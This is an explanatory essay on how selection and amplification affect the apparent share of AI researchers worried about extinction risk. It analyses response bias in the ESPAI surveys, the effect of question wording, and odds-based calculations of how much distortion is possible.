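# How selection and amplification affect which AI researchers' risk concerns become visible

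## What researchers think and what the public sees

Most people have never met anyone who builds AI systems, so they learn what AI researchers think about catastrophic risk from surveys, open letters, resignations and interviews. Selection determines which views enter these channels. Surveys include only the researchers who reply, open letters include only those who sign, and reporters quote a few people out of thousands. Amplification is the extra reach that media, platforms or campaigns then give to some speakers. Together, selection and amplification can make the field look more or less worried than it is.

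On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Two days later Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post, which by then had 24.1 million views, under a headline about nine AI experts. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety,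 now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Nine experts could all be sincere and right in giving such warnings, and readers would still know very little about what the rest of a large field thinks. To find people to survey for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 distinct authors on AI-related papers posted to one preprint server over about four years.

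### Which people

Whether Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" is true depends on who they are. *AI researcher* most usefully means a person who has recently published at a leading AI venue, such as the NeurIPS conference. The research group AI Impacts surveyed this population in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Employees of AI companies are a different but overlapping group, since only some of them publish. Safety specialists, whose job is to reduce the risk, overlap with both groups.

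Estimates of AI risk can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites a 2022 exercise in which several kinds of forecaster estimated how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally, a group of only 15 people.

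Surveys of AI safety specialists need careful interpretation because people tend to join the field when they already worry about AI risk. Under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which polled attendees of an event on existential risk, one commenter objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment", and the reply accepted this as fair for such an event. This selection is not a problem for a survey of safety leaders, but it becomes one when someone quotes the result as the view of "AI experts". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people go and learn the arguments.

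Views also vary among company staff. In a mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Those respondents came from firms in general, while the speakers of September 2026 came mostly from a few frontier companies. Reports that industry researchers think the public worries too much and reports that they fear extinction could therefore both be accurate, because they could describe different people.

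### Which concern

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A *concerned researcher* is one who puts at least a 10% chance on an extinction-level outcome from AI. The 10% threshold is a convention, and changing it changes how many researchers count as concerned. The commentator Hanania reproduces a December 2024 survey in which about three quarters of respondents gave an estimate of at least 1%, about half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

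Estimates of the probability of the same event may not be comparable, because they can cover different time spans or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His figure could be much lower if he allowed for the chance of regulation, so it cannot be compared directly with Hubinger's.

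"Catastrophic" covers an even wider range of outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which polls experts over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to produce catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so an expert could accept all 18 judgements and still think extinction vanishingly unlikely.

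Other surveys measure people's greatest worry or their views on policy instead of probabilities. Existential risk was the greatest worry in 3.4% of the free-text answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected. This figure doesn't show how likely respondents thought extinction was, because someone can worry most about misuse and still put the probability of extinction at 10%. Policy views can also differ from probability estimates, since a researcher may see a serious risk but doubt that slowing AI development would reduce it.

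A single small poll shows how much room these choices leave. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results:

| Measure of concern | Share of the 103 |
| --- | --- |
| Finds it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity within five years | 64% |
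| Wants development of the most advanced systems slowed | almost 40% |
| Expects AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative | 9.7% |

A journalist could truthfully write that two thirds of these researchers are worried, or that one in ten is. With 103 people, chance alone could shift the larger figures by nearly ten points. Wording on policy also matters. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour a broader option, "slowing or stopping" frontier development.

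Some researchers decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, from AI before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and others said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Anyone calculating the share of respondents who are concerned has to decide whether to count the last group as unconcerned or exclude them.

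### What the audience concludes

Public accounts of a finding often omit which group it describes and how the risk was defined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes the hundreds of prominent people who signed a 2023 statement on extinction, one famous researcher's estimate of 20%, and the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That 38% is a minority. A majority in the same survey gave at least a 5% chance, the figure in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The majority supports the claim better than the 38% does, but it is still some way from a consensus.

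The 3.4% figure doesn't show that the other respondents were unconcerned about existential threat, because the survey asked for their single greatest worry and they could have had others. Yet Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by the same team, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

The public's own fears are distinct from its beliefs about what researchers fear. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, taken on 13–15 September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Those respondents may have been deferring to researchers or may have had their own reasons. To learn what people think researchers believe, a pollster has to ask them to estimate what share of researchers hold a given view.

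### From a view to a headline

An audience learns a researcher's opinion only after the researcher expresses it, by answering questions, signing a statement or speaking, and somebody reports it. The *true share* is the proportion of the whole group that is concerned, whether or not its members say so. The *visible share* is the proportion of concerned people among those whose views reach the audience.

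Survey answers are a weaker guide to what AI researchers think than they appear. Commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano argued that typical machine-learning researchers, like most of the public, have not thought very seriously about AI's impacts and answer from intuition. Some may have no estimate until they are asked for one. Respondents can also object to the questions they answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), telling Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction".

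People mostly choose for themselves whether to attend a public event on AI risk, so audiences are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers had averaged 16.2%, with a median of 5%, on the ESPAI question from which the organisers adapted theirs. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap. According to the paper, the different population, altered wording, different answer format and more than two years of AI progress probably do too.

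People may also keep their concerns to themselves. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which has hundreds of signatories, came with the explanation that voicing concern about the most severe risks "can be difficult". Coxon went further and said that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. Both sources want the concern heard, and outsiders cannot check private conversations. O'Donovan and colleagues complain instead that public debate amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists and leaves most researchers unheard. These accounts are compatible, because reluctance affects who speaks and amplification affects who gets reported.

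### The odds formula

The two effects combine by multiplication, and odds make the sum simple. The odds of concern are the number of concerned people divided by the number of unconcerned people, so a true share of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Then:

> visible odds = true odds × ratio of speaking rates × ratio of coverage rates

The ratio of speaking rates is how many times as likely a concerned person is to speak as an unconcerned one. Among people who have spoken, the ratio of coverage rates is how many times as likely a concerned person is to be reported on as an unconcerned one. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

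In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 are concerned about AI risk. If 3% of the concerned researchers and 1% of the others speak publicly, 6 concerned and 8 unconcerned researchers come forward. If reporters cover half of those concerned researchers and a quarter of the unconcerned ones, the public hears from 3 concerned researchers and 2 unconcerned ones. The ratio of concerned to unconcerned researchers rises from 0.25 in the field to 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5 in the coverage, because concerned researchers are three times as likely to speak and twice as likely to be covered when they do. They make up 20% of the field but 60% of the researchers the public hears from, even if everyone is honest.

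Now reverse both ratios, so that the concerned are a third as likely to speak and half as likely to get coverage. The odds fall to 0.25 ÷ 6, about 0.042, and the visible share is 4%. The same arithmetic for other true shares:

| True share | Visible share if filters favour the concerned sixfold | Visible share if filters favour the unconcerned sixfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | 1% |
| 20% | 60% | 4% |
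| 40% | 80% | 10% |
| 80% | 96% | 40% |

Distortion depends only on how often concerned researchers speak and get covered relative to unconcerned ones. If 99% of each group keeps quiet, the visible share of concerned researchers is still accurate on average, though a small sample will be noisy. Differences in speaking and coverage can also cancel, as when concerned researchers speak three times as often but get a third as much coverage each time. The visible share alone is therefore weak evidence of the true share. If 60% of the researchers an audience sees are concerned, the true share could be 20% (when concerned researchers are six times as likely to be seen), 60% (when both groups are equally likely to be seen), or 90% (when unconcerned researchers are six times as likely to be seen).

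In a survey, the ratio of speaking rates is the *response ratio*, or how many times as likely concerned people are to answer as unconcerned people. The coverage ratio is 1 if the surveyors count every reply. In his comment on ESPAI, Christiano worked backwards from the share of respondents who are concerned to the true share. If 40% of respondents are concerned and concerned people were three times as likely to respond, the true share is about 20% (more precisely, 18%). He thought a ratio of three was implausibly large and said that even two would surprise him.

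The formula can also show how strong a filter would have to be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from eleven named people. Ten are at 10% or higher, and the exception is the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, at under 0.01%. That gives odds of 10, about sixteen times the odds of 0.6 implied by the 38% in ESPAI. Part of the difference arises because the list includes Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, who are not AI researchers. The 38% is also affected by selection.

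The formula counts each person equally, although one post can reach 24 million screens and another only 40. To measure reach, the coverage rate has to be replaced with the average audience per speaker. The formula also sorts people into just two groups, so it misses any tendency for a 70% risk estimate to spread further than a 10% one. Finally, it assumes that people who speak say what they think. An executive who privately fears extinction but sounds relaxed in public is put in the wrong group, and the audience sees one more unconcerned expert.

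Whether a sample of researchers is biased or representative does not determine whether their opinions are correct. If concerned researchers speak up more because they have studied the problem harder, the visible share overstates how common their view is, but that view may still be the better-informed one. If they speak up more because alarm brings attention, their arguments still have to be judged on their merits. A skewed sample can even settle some questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. A single sincere researcher who does is enough to refute that.

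## Who answered the largest surveys of AI researchers

Estimating what share of AI researchers are worried requires a sample, and many of the percentages in public debate come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Most of the argument over who responds concerns the 2023 wave, which is the largest.

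### How the 2023 invitations went out

Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found 20,066 email addresses in the papers and other sources. Messages to 1,607 of these bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

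Each author got a private link. An open link travels through networks of people who care about the subject, so enthusiasts can end up overrepresented among the respondents. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned neither risk nor extinction, so a researcher who finds talk of extinction silly had no obvious reason to delete it. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails named some of the organisers and their affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn) and linked to earlier waves of the survey.

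Before the main mailing, Grace and colleagues ran a test in which they offered $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The main invitations went out on 15 October 2023, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes to complete. Payment also gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part, though it's probably a weaker reason for a highly paid company researcher than for a doctoral student.

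The organisers showed each respondent a random selection of the questions so they could cover many topics in 15 minutes. Some readers saw that only a few hundred people answered a given question and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it. According to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered the first type of question that mentioned extinction and 95% answered some version of the second.

### What the respondents answered

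Everybody got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These differed in the cause they named and the period they covered. Grace and colleagues report these results:

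| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

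Between 38% and 51% of respondents therefore count as concerned, depending on the question. Some of that range is logically inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents who were asked about loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 points higher than those who were asked the general question. That gap is about two and a half times the standard error for groups of this size, and it went in the same direction in 2022. People seem to find a danger easier to imagine when the question names it specifically.

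The format probably matters too. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, so respondents should have given it at least as much probability as extinction, but they gave it less. One possible reason is that they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one. A survey whose results shift by ten points with the wording cannot measure concern more precisely than that, whoever answers it.

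Respondents also disagreed widely. The middle 90% of answers to the general extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

### Where people dropped out

Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question. Of those who answered any questions, 2,650 (95%) finished.

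Katja Grace, who leads the survey, emphasizes the 95% completion rate in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She argues that if sceptics found the extinction questions ridiculous, some would have quit when they reached them, but hardly anyone did. She also considers a worst case in which the 5% who didn't finish were the least concerned respondents, and the least concerned 5% of those who finished skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance of extinction. The share of concerned respondents would change a little more, falling from 47% to about 42% on the general extinction question.

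The 492 people who opened the survey and left could see at most three pages before it required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them were unconcerned, which is very unlikely, adding them to the respondents would lower the 47% to 40%.

These reassuring calculations cover only the 492 people who dropped out, about 3% of the 15,681 who received an invitation and did not respond. The other 15,189 never opened the survey, so the low drop-out rate is only indirect evidence about them. Grace argues that if many researchers had stayed away because they guessed that extinction would come up, others who hadn't guessed should have left on finding out. That seems reasonable, but someone who is ten minutes into the survey and five minutes from receiving $50 has a reason to continue that someone looking at an unopened email lacks.

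Drop-out was a bigger problem in the 2022 wave, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished. For that reason, the 2022 results, including the finding that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, need more caution than the 2023 results.

### Comparing respondents with people who ignored the invitation

Grace and colleagues also drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, then used public information to make a best guess at each person's gender, region, PhD start year, citation count, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

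Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The overall response rate was 15%, which implies that about 10% of industry researchers answered. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample, so this ratio is based on roughly a hundred people. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Highly cited researchers also answered less often.

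Over- or underrepresentation of any of these groups skews the results only if its members' views differ from those of other respondents. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so the shortage of women may have slightly raised the share of concerned respondents.

The shortage of researchers from Asia, by contrast, lowers the share of concerned respondents. Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those from North America and Europe. About 39% of respondents to one of the main timing questions had studied in Asia. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the field would be about 46%. Adding those seven points to their weight would raise the share of concerned respondents by only about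 one point, even if researchers from Asia were 15 points more likely to be concerned than other researchers.

The measured imbalances are real but partly cancel out, and correcting them would barely change the headline figures. This evidence is useful, though limited, because public information shows where people work and when they began their doctorates, but not what they fear. Grace and colleagues found that most of these traits had no statistically significant link to respondents' beliefs about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how it would turn out. A sample could therefore closely match the field on all these traits and still include too many or too few worried people.

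The comparison also leaves out anyone who was not invited to take the survey. "Industry" here means any company whose staff published at the six venues. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report from Portfolio, says the 2024 survey team thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less and less at these venues. If so, the survey provides little information about the colleagues Jacob Coxon described when he resigned from Anthropic.

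### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best argument against a large bias comes from a survey question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). AI Impacts reports that respondents who chose "very little" or "a little" gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample.

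The reasoning is that people who barely remember thinking about a subject can hardly have responded out of passion for it, and are unlikely to have recognised the organisers' names. The median would still be 5% if everyone with a strong or moderate interest were excluded. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", so professional AI safety researchers made up roughly a tenth of the sample at most. Grace thinks they probably did respond more often than others, since a handful wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

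This rules out one explanation of the 5%, that activists packed the survey. A subtler bias could remain, because people can have a leaning without having thought much, and if Christiano is right, most respondents answer from intuition anyway. Suppose two researchers have each spent five minutes thinking about the future of AI. One finds it vaguely unsettling and opens the email, while the other thinks forecasting it is a waste of time and deletes the email. Both would have ticked "very little" if they had answered. If there are many such pairs, the answers of the low-thought group lean towards concern. Comparing that group with the rest of the sample cannot reveal this bias, because everyone in the comparison chose to answer.

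The argument also concerns the median, while the most widely quoted figure is the share of respondents who give at least 10%. A group's median can be 5% whether hardly anyone in it or nearly half of it gives 10% or more. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, so they do seem to raise the upper end. If such people were more likely to respond, they somewhat inflated the share giving at least 10%, even though they did not change the median.

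This requires the share of each group that gives at least 10%. Grace and colleagues print something close to it in an appendix, but the numbers cannot all be correct. They report that 34% of the people who had thought little about the subject, and 71% of those who had thought a lot, put more than a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. The same appendix gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, but if 71% of a group is above 10%, its median must be too.

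Two of the figures for extremely good outcomes clash in the same way:

| Group and outcome | Share giving more than 10% | Median | Compatible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thought little, extremely bad | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Thought a lot, extremely bad | 71% | 5% | No |
| Thought little, extremely good | 68% | 10% | No |
| Thought a lot, extremely good | 41% | 15% | No |

The printed shares don't fit the overall total either. With 621 people in the low-thought group and 1,113 in the high-thought group, they imply that about 1,000 people in those two groups gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more. But the overall share was 38% of the 2,704 people who answered that question, or only about 1,030. That leaves fewer than 30 of the 900 or more respondents with a "moderate" amount of thought, which would make them far less concerned than people who had thought either less or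 more.

Most of these inconsistencies might come from a single error, if the table swapped the 71% and the 41% for people who had thought a lot. Then 41% of that group would have put more than 10% on the extremely bad outcome, which fits their median of 5%, and 71% would have put more than 10% on the extremely good outcome, which fits their median of 15%. To match the total, the middle group's share would have to be a little under 40%, between the shares of the other two groups. The remaining inconsistency, a median of 10% with 68% above it, would disappear if "more than 10%" meant "at least 10%", and the paper uses the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere.

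The explanation that figures were swapped fits well, but it is still a guess. A recount of the anonymised data, which are public, would settle the matter. In December 2024 the AI Impacts blog also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, by Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's co-authors. The 34% and the 71% are too unreliable to use until a recount confirms or corrects them. Taken at face value, they suggest that studying AI risk doubles the number of people who worry about it and that enthusiasts greatly inflate the survey's results. If the figures were swapped, the real gap between the groups is only about seven points.

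### What the critics object to

An obvious criticism of the survey is that only 15% of the people invited responded. Grace and colleagues reply that this rate is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. They also paid participants and sent reminders, which many surveys of researchers don't do. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace adds that a similar-sized survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

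This reply shows that the organisers did their work well, but a survey with a typical response rate can still produce a biased result. A low response rate distorts the result only if concerned and unconcerned researchers respond at different rates.

Tim van Erven complained in Scientific American about the survey's emphasis on human extinction, and sceptics who dislike that focus might refuse the next invitation. Grace disputes that extinction dominates the survey. She points out that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example, and that the direct question about extinction came at the end. Van Erven did answer, so the results include his estimates, but they would miss researchers who share his opinion and ignored the invitation.

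There is a little evidence on how many people declined on principle. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain why they had not taken part. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, 12 used it. Two of the 12 said they declined partly to keep such research from building support for slowing AI down or from drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts therefore allows that principled refusal could account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks that unlikely. Twelve volunteers are far too few to settle the question. Grace also notes that lack of time is an ambiguous reason, because someone too busy for the survey might have made time if the subject worried them.

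The organisers' reputation may also attract worried people, since AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation known for its warnings about AI) and none at all. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% for every logo, and the differences between affiliations looked like noise. She says she was trying to raise the response rate, not run a careful experiment, and she varied other parts of the message at the same time. In the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned her by name in their written comments. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was the same 5% in the 2016 wave, when hardly anybody had heard of AI Impacts.

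Critics also object that the 2023 survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing existential risk. Grace answers that funding for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to create some. Funders could more plausibly influence which questions a survey contains than who answers them. The choice of questions affects coverage, since a survey with three differently worded questions about extinction produces more headlines about it than a survey with none.

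Christiano defended the survey on response bias, doubting that response rates differed by even a factor of two between researchers with different views on extinction risk. His judgement deserves some weight because he knows the field well, but Grace and colleagues could not test it. They compared the careers of respondents and non-respondents but had no measure of what the non-respondents believed about extinction.

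A separate objection is that people who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely", though their real estimate might be thousands of times smaller. In a 2022 forecasting study, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI as nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers first showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

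Grace doubts that the same thing explains her results. She argues that a respondent who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that the theory doesn't explain the many answers of 10% and above. Her argument seems right about typing errors, but it is less convincing about the deeper problem that some respondents may have had no settled estimate and might have given a different answer if prompted differently.

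### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. On its website, it calls this wave "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but its 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and that 2,052 people answered, a rate of 10%. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580 for the analysis. The true response rate is uncertain because some of the people who did not answer must also have been invited by mistake.

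The last three waves can be compared on the general extinction question because its wording stayed the same, but only 149 people received that question in 2022.

| Wave | Response rate | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 17% | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% |

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only two points. This can happen because respondents favour round numbers. When slightly fewer than half give 10% or more, the median falls on the popular answer of 5%, and when slightly more than half do, it jumps to 10%. Pooling the answers to the three extinction questions gives a better picture. About 47% of them were 10% or higher in 2023, and Portfolio reports that 51% were in 2024.

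A rise of four points is more than chance would usually produce in samples this large. Researchers may have become more worried during 2024. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% over the same period, so the rise could also mean that unconcerned researchers became less willing to answer. Each wave surveyed a new sample, and different people declined to answer, so the figures cannot distinguish a change in opinion from a change in who replied.

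Comparisons between ESPAI waves go wrong most easily when they use answers to different questions. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or something similar when asked about it directly. Grace and colleagues wrote that one in ten respondents in the 2023 wave went that high, but that figure comes from a question in which respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The two figures therefore don't show that extreme concern more than doubled in a year. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while answers to the general extinction question barely moved. A writer could have quoted ESPAI accurately to show either that concern was falling or that it was steady.

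The results of the 2024 wave reached the public in the same month as the warnings from inside the AI companies. Portfolio reported the results under a headline that means, roughly, "It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid". The respondents had answered the survey 21 months before Coxon resigned, but readers could easily have mistaken the figures for the wider field's reaction to the warnings.

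## How much bias it would take, and how to test for it

About 85% of the researchers ESPAI's organisers reached in 2023 did not answer, and nobody has measured what those people believe about extinction. We can still calculate how much their views would have to differ from the respondents' for a given headline finding to be wrong. A small difference would be enough for some findings, but others would require an implausibly large one. Several tests could measure the actual difference, though the attempts so far have been small.

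### What non-response can do to a percentage

The standard formula for the error has two parts:

> bias = non-response rate × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

Bias here means the number of percentage points by which a survey overstates the true share of concerned researchers. It equals the non-response rate times the difference between the respondents' share and the non-respondents' share, because the true share is an average of the two, weighted by the size of each group. If 40% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents are concerned, a survey with 85% non-response overstates concern by 0.85 × 20 = 17 points, and the true share is 23%. If 35% of non-respondents are concerned, the bias is only about 4 points. If the two groups hold the same views, there is no bias, even when 85% of people don't respond.

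These examples use 40%, a round figure from the lower end of ESPAI's results, which run from 38% to 51% depending on the question. With a 15% response rate and no assumptions about the non-respondents, the true share of concerned researchers among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Forty per cent of the 15% who answered is 6% of everyone invited, so the true share is 6% if every non-respondent is unconcerned. If every non-respondent is concerned, it is 6% + 85% = 91%.

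Both extremes seem unlikely, but the survey alone shows only that between 6% and 91% of the invited researchers were concerned. Any narrower estimate depends on a judgement about the people who did not answer. Even if 60% of the invited researchers had answered and 40% of those had been concerned, the true share could still be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

### How strongly concern would have to affect replies

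The response ratio is how many times as likely concerned researchers were to answer a survey as unconcerned ones. Dividing the odds of concern among respondents by this ratio gives the true odds. If 40% of respondents are concerned, the odds among them are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to answer, the true odds would be 0.33, so 25% of researchers would be concerned.

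The table shows the result of this calculation for several ratios, and how many concerned and unconcerned researchers would have had to respond for the overall response rate to be 15%.

| Response ratio | True share | Concerned researchers who answered | Unconcerned researchers who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.4 | 32% | 19% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |
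| 6 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 22 | 3% | 200% | 9% |

The bottom row is impossible because it would require more than 100% of concerned researchers to answer. With a 15% response rate, the ratio can't go above about 10. At that ratio, every concerned researcher has answered and the true share is 6%, the lowest it can be. So someone who believes only 3% of the field is concerned can't explain ESPAI's results by selective replies alone. They would also have to argue that many respondents' answers didn't reflect their real views.

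A true share of 10% is possible but hard to believe, because 60% of concerned researchers would have had to answer an email about "the future of AI progress", and only 10% of everyone else. If concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, the gap would be much smaller, 24% compared with 12%.

The ratio could also be below 1, since concerned researchers might be busier or see little point in another survey. If unconcerned researchers were twice as likely to answer, the true share would be 57%, and if they were 1.4 times as likely, it would be 48%.

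### Why "a sizeable minority" is sturdier than "most"

A small response bias can make a view held by half the field or less look like a slight majority view. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people who hold that view were 1.37 times as likely to respond as people who don't (57.8/42.2), only half of the field would hold it.

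The same calculation works for other majorities in the surveys. The first row comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, in which a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at exactly 0%.

| Answer | Share of respondents | Response ratio that would end the majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 0% chance of an extremely bad outcome (2022) | 75% | 3.0 |
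| Society should give AI safety research more priority (2023) | 70% | 2.3 |
| At least 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome (2023) | 57.8% | 1.37 |
| At least 10% chance of extinction or similar through loss of control (2023) | 51% | 1.04 |

The well-known median of 5% is just as fragile as the 57.8%, because both come from the same respondents. At any ratio above 1.37, fewer than half of the whole field would answer 5% or higher, so the field's median would be below 5%.

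Grace and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers saw a "nontrivial risk" of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They consider the evidence robust because answers were similar across several questions, surveys and groups of respondents. This similarity makes it unlikely that the result comes from one odd wording or one unusual year, but it doesn't rule out selective replies, because a filter that let through too many worried people each time would also produce similar answers. How much bias it would take to overturn the conclusion depends on what "nontrivial" means. If it means anything above zero, the majority could survive quite a lot of bias, but if it means 5%, a modest amount would eliminate the majority.

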